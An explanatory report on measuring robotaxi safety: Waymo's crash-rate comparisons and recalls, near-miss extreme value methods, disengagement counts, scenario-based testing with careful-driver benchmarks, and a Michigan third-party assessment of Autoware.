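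Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. The study's abstract, the institute's announcement and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) also give 68 per cent. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* puts the reduction at roughly 65 per cent and describes it as a result for last year, but the data end in 2024. The 68 per cent figure is correct, although with only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent.

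The institute found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure of 82 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not fully independent, since both use Waymo's mileage and many of the same crash reports. The study also helps explain the front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often.

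The results for San Francisco differ much more. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent there, against 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample. The San Francisco reduction may be smaller partly because police in California record too few minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Los Angeles is also in California. Waymo (2025) cited the under-recording when it removed police-reported crashes from its safety page, though the figures can still be downloaded. The argument is reasonable, but the change also removed one of Waymo's less flattering comparisons from the page.

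The 68 per cent is probably too low in one respect, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but only the human crashes that people did report. Drivers fail to report around half of all crashes, including many that they should report. The method also has limits. Two readers could disagree about a borderline case, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading each account by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

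### Tesla and Zoox

Nobody can do the same calculation for the other American robotaxi companies, because NHTSA requires them to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily.

Teoh and colleagues found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but a crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage. Ten crashes in 10 million miles would be one per million miles, slightly better than Waymo's rate. Ten crashes in 1 million miles would be more than twice the human rate.

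Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, but gives neither the number of crashes nor the distance driven. A new service has usually driven so few miles that a few more or fewer crashes would change its crash rate a great deal. The comparison would also make Tesla look worse than it is if it included every minor crash Tesla reported but only the human crashes reported to police. The report is therefore weak evidence about how safe Tesla's cars are, though it is a reason to ask Tesla for its mileage.

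Crash counts also miss some injuries. Workplace safety records show dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2025, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Engadget. The drivers suffered sprains and whiplash, often because the car braked suddenly. Sudden braking isn't recorded as a crash if nothing hits the car.

### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its figures do set a limit, however. Fatal crashes are part of the "serious injury or worse" category, which contains three crashes, so there can be at most three fatal ones among them. (A crash stays out of that category while Waymo lacks the police report.)

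If Waymo's cars had no fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, one could say with 95 per cent confidence that their fatal crash rate is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles. That limit would be 1.7 with one fatal crash, 2.3 with two and 2.9 with three. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used was 1.09 per 100 million miles. So even a record with no fatal crashes would fall just short of showing that Waymo's cars match human drivers, and a single fatal crash would not rule out a rate well above the human one.

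The comparison is also loose. The national rate includes deaths on every kind of road, such as freeways and country roads, while Waymo counts crashes on the roads it uses, even when other drivers cause them.

Waymo says that its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. If one of the three crashes was fatal and no more fatal crashes followed, the fleet would reach the 435 million miles needed to support the human-level claim about ten months after June 2026. If all three were fatal, it would need about 710 million miles, which it would reach roughly two years after that June. These times are far shorter than the centuries calculated for 100 test cars, but they assume that the software and the places where the cars drive stay the same, and Waymo keeps changing both.

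The sharp fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since many of the same events cause both. Waymo also points out that its cars do not speed and have no human driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. But some failures could kill people without first producing many injuries, so the fall in injuries is only indirect evidence of fewer deaths.

### Flooded roads

Several failures came to light only after the cars had begun carrying passengers. In one case, in April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio failed to stop for flood water, which swept it into a creek, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*.

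According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the company introduced weather restrictions and map changes the same day to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter in May, described in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, while Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

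The filing does not specify what flood tests Waymo had run beforehand. The car slowed for the water, so someone had presumably thought of floods, and it would have passed a test that only checked whether it noticed the water. A test with deep water on a 40 mph road would probably have exposed the fault, but the tester would have had to vary water depth and road speed together.

### Closed lanes and roadworks

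Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). Five months later, its cars began driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six such cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars passed signs closing the ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane.

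Waymo's own reviews identified the pattern, and a passenger also posted footage of their car speeding through a construction zone, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo attributed the failures to software that did not recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

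The problem came back in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's account of the recall filings, counts eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered roadworks on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway service across the country. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 November, according to Rivers. The 11 autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries.

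Roadworks are an obvious thing to test and easy to stage with a closed road and some cones, so a broader set of tests would probably have caught at least the Phoenix failures, where the closures were planned in advance. The failures caused by a conflict between two priorities are harder to stage, because the cones and another apparent hazard have to appear together. The autumn entries suggest that the tests of the June software missed some ways of closing a lane, although Waymo has not published those tests.

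The seven entries on 18 May are also a real example of failures that are not independent, since seven cars with the same software made similar mistakes that day.

### School buses and police officers

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and wait until the lights go off. Waymo's cars often stopped correctly but then drove on too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure became public through complaints from outside the company. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about a letter documenting 19 violations in Austin and asked whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed one in December 2025, after updating its software.

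That update may not have worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars because most of the violations that it knew of came after the date Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports the inquiry, which has not yet established why the violations continued.

The recall over police hand signals concerned a similar mistake. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped for an officer directing traffic at a junction. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When they had passed, the car drove off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo found that the software did not retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished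 a software update on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November.

Testers could have staged both situations with a bus, an actor and a few other cars. But a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a success in both. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's tests ended there. The failures at least show that a test needs to run until the danger has passed, and that the tester has to decide in advance when that is.

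### Smoke and stalled fleets

In July 2026 Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles that could fail to identify smoke. Engadget reports that one had driven into the scene of an active emergency after a software glitch. Smoke is an easy hazard to foresee and fairly easy to produce on a test track, so a test could plausibly have found the fault. The likelihood depends on the density of the smoke, the light and the sensors involved, none of which are in the brief public account.

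A different kind of failure occurred in Wuhan, China, where a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure* because one cause disables many vehicles, or several safeguards, at once. Waymo's cars similarly halted in San Francisco traffic during widespread power cuts in December 2025, causing gridlock, according to IBTimes UK.

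Stopping is often the safest response to a fault in a single car, but a hundred stopped cars can block a district, including the routes that ambulances and fire engines need. Tests of one car at a time cannot reveal this problem, however many miles they cover. A developer could test for it by cutting off a service the whole fleet shares, in a simulation or an exercise with many cars. The published accounts do not identify the part that failed in Wuhan, so it is unclear whether such a test would have revealed that fault. Engadget reports only that the cars stopped, not how the Chinese authorities responded.

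### How a low crash rate can hide a failure mode

Most of these failures barely affect Waymo's published comparison. It covers miles driven in five areas, and San Antonio is not one of them. The figures for human drivers leave out freeways, where the cars entered the roadworks. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count.

A failure mode can also stay hidden on the roads the comparison does cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software has ten failure modes, each causing one serious crash per billion miles. Each would have about a 76 per cent chance of causing no serious crash in 271.3 million miles, so seven or eight of the ten would probably still be undiscovered. All ten together would cause one serious crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the Waymo fleet's rate so far and about 95 per cent below the human rate.

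Waymo's good record is evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but the software could have the same record and still contain several serious faults that nobody has found. Faults that have rarely mattered so far may cause trouble more often when the cars drive in new conditions. For example, a fault that depends on deep water may cause no trouble in years of driving in Phoenix, then appear within months of opening service in a city that floods.

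## Near misses and minor crashes as evidence about serious ones

Waymo's three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles are too few to show whether the latest software has changed how often such crashes happen. Near misses are much more common, so a company could record many of them between software updates. It would then have to work out how many crashes a given number of near misses implies.

### Measuring how close two road users came

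*Time to collision* is the time left before two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car directly behind another vehicle, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car doing 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lorry doing 15, has a time to collision of 30/(25 − 15) = 3 seconds. If the car slows to 15 metres per second, it is no longer on a collision course, so it has no time to collision. A car following 5 metres behind a lorry at the same speed has none either, although it would probably crash if the lorry braked hard.

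*Post-encroachment time* is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car reaches a spot 1.2 seconds after a pedestrian steps out of it, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Calculating it requires no assumption about what anyone would have done next, but it can be calculated only when both road users pass through the same spot. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) uses both post-encroachment time and time to collision, because time to collision also covers pedestrians who stop before they reach the vehicle's path.

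A near miss is an event without a collision in which one of these measures falls below a set limit, often 1.5 seconds for time to collision. Researchers also look for near misses in recorded ship traffic. Time to collision assumes constant speed and a straight path, which *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) warns can distort the results for turning vehicles. *HERMES* (2026) cites a finding that both measures are less reliable when software derives them automatically than when researchers calculate them from the true paths.

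### Extending the tail to a collision

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the chance of floods higher than any on record. Road safety researchers use it to estimate crash rates from near misses, in four steps:

1. Find the smallest time to collision in each encounter, choose a threshold such as 1 second, and keep only the encounters below it.
2. Calculate how far each of these went past the threshold. An encounter with a time to collision of 0.7 seconds has an *exceedance* of 0.3 seconds, and a collision has an exceedance of the full second.
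3. Fit a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the exceedances. For a strict enough threshold, this distribution approximates the exceedances of a very wide range of random processes.
4. Extend the fitted curve to the point of collision, read off the probability, and multiply it by the number of near misses past the threshold in a year.

If the threshold is *s* seconds, the probability that a near miss past it turns out to be a collision is

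*R* = (1 + *ξs*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

The scale, *σ*, describes how far past the threshold the near misses typically go, and the shape, *ξ*, describes how quickly the tail thins out. At *ξ* = 0 the formula becomes e^(−*s*/*σ*), so each further tenth of a second removes the same share of the remaining cases. If *ξ* is positive, the tail thins out more slowly. If *ξ* is negative, the tail ends at a distance of *σ*/|*ξ*| past the threshold, and the predicted crash rate is zero if that comes before the point of collision.

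The prediction is very sensitive to the shape parameter. The table describes a made-up junction with a threshold of 1 second, a scale of 0.25 seconds and 1,000 near misses a year.

| Shape *ξ* | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Predicted crashes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.5 per cent | 35 |
| 0 | 1.8 per cent | 18 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 per cent | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.03 per cent | 0.3 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

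Real data rarely give a precise enough estimate of the shape to choose between these rows. In *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated a shape of −0.187 for one Canadian junction, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.301 to −0.050. At the made-up junction, shapes within that interval would give anywhere from no crashes to about 12 a year.

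The estimates also depend on the threshold. A loose threshold includes mostly ordinary driving, which the generalised Pareto distribution does not describe, while a strict one leaves few near misses and makes the estimates very uncertain. Analysts usually plot the estimated parameters for many thresholds and pick one from a range where the estimates look stable, so two analysts can reasonably choose different thresholds.

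### Comparing predictions with recorded crashes

Yue and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the threshold at three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. They measured post-encroachment times between following vehicles in 11 hours of video, and compared the resulting crash predictions with insurers' records of rear-end crashes from 2013 to 2015. Their preferred model estimates the threshold together with the other parameters. It predicted 5.3, 0.0 and 3.5 crashes a year at the three junctions, where the recorded rates were 4.7, 0.3 and 3.3.

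These predictions are very close for 11 hours of video, but the 95 per cent intervals for the two busier sites run from 0 to 52 and from 0 to 38. At the third junction, a threshold picked from plots gave a much worse prediction, of 357 crashes a year instead of 3.3. A good fit to the near misses did not guarantee a good prediction either. The preferred model had the best fit of the five versions that Yue and colleagues tried, but the second-best predicted 131 crashes a year at that junction, and one with a far worse fit predicted 3.7.

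In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) applied the method to simulated near misses at five junctions in Leeds. The simulated drivers came from a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. When the researchers analysed each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95 per cent intervals around the crash rates that police recorded from 2021 to 2023. The average error was 0.61 crashes a year. Pooling the hours reduced the average error to 0.56, but only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals.

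That error is large for junctions with only 0.33 to 2.67 crashes a year. Guessing one crash a year at every junction would have given an average error of 0.53, although choosing that number would have required crash records. The paper's formula also ignores how many near misses pass the threshold. It treats each observation period as if it contained one, so counting them would raise the predictions for periods with more. The study does give a reason to prefer near misses to simulated crashes. Counting the simulator's own crashes gave either zero or far too many, including 47,304 a year at one junction, probably because the model's training data included few or no real crashes.

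### Using the method for automated vehicles

In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson estimated collision frequency from a 250,000-kilometre field test and found the estimates reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. The test distance was less than a thousandth of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but rear-end collisions are far more common than deaths.

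The result depends on how one measures closeness to a collision. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, found that a measure tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable worked best. A car can have a positive time to collision and still be certain to crash, because it no longer has room to brake or steer away. He also proposed monitoring near misses across a fleet in service, so that a company could withdraw unsafe software before it caused many crashes. In a simulated test, this reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe system compared with waiting for actual crashes.

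Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, applied extreme value theory to field data from Volvo vehicles. They measured the braking a car needs to avoid a collision as a share of the most it can achieve. They estimated the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals, and argue that the method reduces the amount of testing needed. Five of the six authors work for Volvo, which would benefit from shorter tests. The confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty within the statistical model, and would be just as narrow if the model left out an important cause of crashes.

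Some studies use automated vehicles only as moving sensors. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work that used the vehicles' recordings from San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate crash risk on particular roads. Those estimates do not measure how safe the automated vehicles are.

### When a crash is not a worse near miss

All of these estimates assume that near misses and crashes come from the same process, so that a crash is simply a worse near miss. In *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), the mathematical version of this assumption is that the process must be smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed.

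The assumption is plausible for rear-end collisions. According to *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023), the vehicle in front may behave identically in a near miss and a crash, and the outcome depends on how quickly and how hard the driver behind brakes. But the evidence is mixed even for these collisions. In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzen (2014) examined the 100-Car study, which recorded people's everyday driving, and found a severe discrepancy between near misses and crashes in which the car struck the vehicle ahead.

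Part of the problem may be how researchers find near misses. In SHRP 2, a later and much larger American study, an algorithm searched the recordings for signs such as harsh braking and swerves, and experts then checked the video, according to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024). This method finds drivers who reacted at the last moment, but it can miss those who were looking at a phone, never reacted and avoided a crash by luck. Such drivers may cause many of the crashes.

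Automated driving systems can fail in a way that makes this problem much worse. For example, a perception system might never detect a dark mattress lying on the road. If the mattress is in the car's lane, the car hits it without braking. If it is in the next lane, the car drives past normally and records no near miss, because it cannot calculate a time to collision with something it has not detected. The crash therefore happens without a series of increasingly close near misses before it.

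Suppose near misses with detected objects correctly imply one crash per 10 million miles, but the car also hits an object it cannot detect once every 2 million miles. The true rate is six crashes per 10 million miles, but applying extreme value theory to the near misses gives an estimate of one. Collecting more near misses would narrow the confidence interval around that estimate without correcting it.

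Roadside cameras, or better software for analysing the recordings later, could find some of the missing near misses, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the way of a car that never slowed down. But these events would be about as rare as the objects the car cannot detect, and a handful of them among thousands of ordinary near misses would barely change the fitted curve. Engineers would learn more by investigating each one.

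Most near-miss methods also consider only encounters between vehicles, and *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* notes that they leave out kerbs, barriers and lane edges. A Waymo car heading into flood water or an empty closed lane may not be on course to hit another road user, so there would be no time to collision to measure. Extreme value theory is therefore best suited to failures that vary by degree, such as braking slightly late or leaving too small a gap.

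### The ratio of minor to serious accidents

A simpler approach is to assume a fixed ratio between minor and serious accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every workplace accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. The idea became known as Heinrich's triangle, which is drawn with the serious accidents at the top. Road safety researchers use a similar "safety pyramid", which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) includes in its account of near-miss methods. If the ratio were fixed, a company could calculate its rate of serious crashes from its count of minor ones.

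Even among human drivers, the ratio of near misses to crashes varies with what researchers count. The 100-Car data contain 68 crashes and 760 near misses, or about 11 per crash, according to *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022). The SHRP 2 data in *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) contain 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near misses, or fewer than four per crash.

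The ratio is even less reliable for a machine, because it may avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. Waymo's human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for each serious one, while Waymo's own cars have had 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would predict about ten serious ones, but there were three. For another system, the human ratio could easily predict too few. A system that never bumps the car in front but fails to detect overturned lorries on motorways would have few minor crashes and some very serious ones.

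### Counting takeovers by safety drivers

Companies that test with a safety driver often report *disengagements*, in which the driver takes over from the system, and California requires them to do so every year. Disengagements are common enough to show trends. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, analysed 528 of them from 51 months of Waymo's testing. They fitted eight statistical models of how software improves as engineers fix faults, and corrected the models for their past errors. Their best estimate was that the car had an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement.

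Takeovers are weak evidence about crashes, partly because their frequency depends on how cautious and alert the driver is, and on the route. A car might need a takeover every 1,000 miles in the city and every 20,000 miles on freeways. If the company cuts city driving from 80 per cent of its miles to 20 per cent, the average distance between takeovers rises from about 1,200 miles to about 4,200, with no change to the software.

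Zhao and colleagues also warn that judging safety by disengagements per mile could encourage companies to lower the rate without making the car safer. The easiest way would be to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. They consider the trend in the rate useful for planning tests. Individual takeovers are also worth studying, because a driver may step in when the car meets a situation nobody had thought to test.

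## Scenario catalogues and the problem of unlisted situations

After a safety driver takes over, engineers can reconstruct the situation and run every later version of the software through it. Scenario-based testing does this on a large scale. Testers keep a catalogue of difficult situations and run the system through each one, in simulation or on a track, instead of waiting for the situations to occur on the road.

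### From a description to a test run

A catalogue entry begins as a short description, such as "a car in the next lane moves across in front of the car under test", which engineers call a cut-in. The testers choose parameters, the quantities that make one cut-in different from another, and give each a range. The gap might be 5 to 60 metres, the closing speed 0 to 15 metres per second, and the road surface anything from dry to icy. Choosing one value from each range gives a concrete run, such as a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second on a dry road.

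The number of possible runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10¹⁰ combinations. If each run lasts ten seconds, 1,000 simulators working in real time would need about three years to get through them, and an eleventh parameter would raise that to about 32 years. Faster simulators help, but a few more parameters cancel the gain.

Testers therefore simplify their scenarios. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-in with only two parameters, the gap and the relative speed. Two are enough because the other car holds its speed and does not react to the car under test. Software can also pick out the hardest combinations of parameter values.

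### Where the scenarios come from

Traffic recordings show how people normally drive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset to find out which gaps and speeds are realistic. Recordings contain few crashes, so testers also use crash reports, but these mostly describe human drivers' mistakes. Waymo has drawn on recorded everyday driving, crash databases and its own road tests to build a database of thousands of situations that call for urgent braking or steering, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*.

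Experts can add dangers that appear in neither source. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a hazard analysis and have a language model turn each written scenario into simulator code. In their evaluation of 200 scenarios, 94.2 per cent of the code compiled, and they reported 91.5 per cent agreement between the code and the written descriptions. Someone still has to check the code, because passing a wrongly coded scenario doesn't show that a car can handle the intended one.

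PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving, organised scenarios in layers. The layers cover the road's layout, its signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, the moving road users, the weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages from traffic lights. A team with a scenario for a cut-in on a straight, dry road can go through the layers and consider how roadworks or low sun would change it.

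ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, groups dangerous scenarios by the part of driving they disturb. Glare disturbs the car's perception, another vehicle cutting in disturbs its planning in traffic, and ice disturbs its control of its movement. The standard deals mainly with dangers that arise without any component failing.

Both schemes help a team find neglected combinations of things it already knows about. They help less with Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign. The sign belongs in one PEGASUS layer and the worker in another, and a team could list both without realising that the sign's meaning can change when someone is holding it.

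### A careful driver as the pass mark

If another car cuts in two metres ahead of a self-driving car and brakes hard, a crash may be physically unavoidable, so testers need a rule for which crashes count as failures. One common rule is to fail the self-driving car only if a careful human driver would have avoided the crash.

UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, includes a simple model of a competent and careful human driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, it shrinks by 11.5 metres before the braking starts and by another 9.5 metres before the two speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a crash if the gap was at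 least 21 metres when the risk became visible. A machine that began braking after half a second would need only 14.5 metres, so some crashes that count as unavoidable under the model could be avoided by a fast machine.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Waymo's Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) argue against using a fixed reaction time, because people react sooner when a danger develops quickly and it is often unclear when to start measuring. Their alternative is called NIEON, for a "non-impaired" driver with "eyes on the conflict". Its reaction time depends on the situation, and they fitted it to real crashes and near misses in which the driver was looking at the road. They acknowledge that no human driver is always sober, awake and attentive, as NIEON is.

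In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD, for "Reference Driver", which its researchers developed with Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts, while ReD also models how the driver chooses between braking and swerving. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how it works:

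1. The model driver judges the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it appears to grow.
2. It imagines many ways the other vehicle might move, favouring those that follow the rules of the road until the vehicle breaks one.
3. If its own current plan leads to a bad outcome in these imagined futures, a quantity called surprise builds up.
4. When the surprise reaches a threshold, the model driver compares a limited number of new plans and takes the best one it finds.

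In one run, two cars travelled at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the one in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 to move its foot, so it began braking after 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared the ReD driver model with people in driving simulators. When an oncoming car drifted straight towards them at a shallow angle, most of the 21 or 22 people collided with it, and ReD collided in 82.3 per cent of runs. Letting ReD consider ten times as many plans cut this to 51.6 per cent. They chose the lower planning capacity because it resembles human limits. This makes ReD a better model of people but a lower standard for self-driving cars, since a car that crashed in 70 per cent of these runs would still do better than ReD.

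Waymo describes ReD as fully automated and potentially suitable for thousands of scenarios, but the published evidence covers three. The researchers set the parameters by hand to match two of them, then tried the same settings on the third. They also programmed the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario, and the other vehicle never reacted to the model driver. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test ReD on more scenarios. Outside testing matters because Waymo helped develop the pass mark it uses for its own cars.

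### Re-running fatal crashes

Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues used police records to reconstruct 72 that happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo later operated. They then replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software in simulation, one driver at a time.

In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, and it avoided every crash. This result partly follows from the design of the test, because software that stops at red lights will not repeat a crash that a person caused by running one. Although the software did not make these particular human mistakes, the simulations cannot show which mistakes of its own it might make.

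The other 39 simulations were a harder test, because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided the crash in 82 per cent and made it less severe in another 10 per cent. In the remaining three (8 per cent), another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind and the outcome hardly changed.

The later study compared the software's emergency reactions with NIEON's. SAE, the engineering society, published it in April 2026, although Waymo's own version dates from 2022. The study left out the three rear-end crashes and covered the 16 cases in which the Waymo car had to brake or swerve urgently. In the other 20 cases, the car's ordinary driving apparently made urgent action unnecessary.

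| Result in 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Crashes made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Crashes with no improvement | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93 per cent | 84 per cent |

Waymo's software avoided two more crashes than NIEON, and slightly different reconstructions might have changed those two results. Scanlon and colleagues ran each reconstruction of the original 72 crashes only once, without varying the uncertain speeds and positions. NIEON also started every emergency at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. This isolates the quality of the emergency reaction, but NIEON benefited from Waymo's cautious approach, so its score does not estimate how an attentive person would have done from the start.

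Scanlon and colleagues also warn that the crashes they used may not represent those that automated cars would have, and that judging a system by these crashes alone could lead engineers to fit its design too closely to a few cases. They do not treat the results as a full estimate of the software's effect on safety.

### The Michigan assessment

Waymo designed and ran those tests itself. Researchers at the University of Michigan have proposed an assessment that an outside body could carry out without access to a car's software, and published it in two parts in October 2026. It consists of a Behavioral Competency Test and a Driving Intelligence Test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version, called the first of these the Driver Licensing Test.

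The competency test uses a catalogue of 14 driving skills, including ordinary ones such as following another car. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a catalogue of only unusual situations would miss most of these crashes.

For each skill, the testers calculate how hard the car would have to brake in each test case to avoid a crash, and compare this with how hard people braked in recorded traffic. They drop cases that need hardly any braking and cases that need harder braking than anyone in the recordings managed. They run each remaining case three times, and the car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

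Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The software passed the tests for six driving skills, including responding to a vehicle cutting in and stopping for a traffic light, and failed the tests for eight others.

| Failed skill | Test cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
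| Responding to a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79 per cent |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71 per cent |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 56 per cent |
| Responding to a vehicle that merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46 per cent |
| Turning right | 37 | 32 per cent |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7 per cent |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 3 per cent |
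| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3 per cent |

Autoware was often too cautious in the skills it passed. It overreacted to 81 per cent of the cut-ins, for example, and needlessly hard braking can cause a crash behind the car.

The Driving Intelligence Test replaces the catalogue with complete trips through simulated traffic. Each simulated driver occasionally overlooks a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often this happens until human drivers crashed in the simulator about as often as they do in Michigan, roughly three times per million miles. The simulator then makes dangerous behaviour more common and corrects the crash rate for this afterwards. (The group's earlier work had used trained virtual drivers for the same purpose, as described in Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023).)

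Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile. That is one crash every 332 miles, about a thousand times the human rate. Liu and colleagues also highlight three faults that the trips exposed:

- Autoware sometimes stopped for good in a small roundabout, after replanning its path around a vehicle that edged in.
- It did not slow for aggressive drivers who were about to take its right of way.
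- It stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light, because it expected a vehicle facing a red light to keep going.

Liu and colleagues present these as evidence that the test can find unknown failures. The roundabout fault supports this, since it occurred only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, and Autoware's developers fixed it after hearing about it. The other two are less convincing. Autoware's manual already listed the red-light problem, and the competency test already included a vehicle merging into a roundabout. Even the first fault arose from vehicles and roads that somebody had put into the simulator. The test can find unlisted combinations of things people have modelled, but not a hazard that nobody has modelled, such as a flood.

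The assessment also did not test whether Autoware could detect other road users, a large part of the driving task, because the researchers gave it their true positions. They simulated only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, on roads with a 30 mph limit. Liu and colleagues accept that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate is weak evidence of how often robotaxis would crash.

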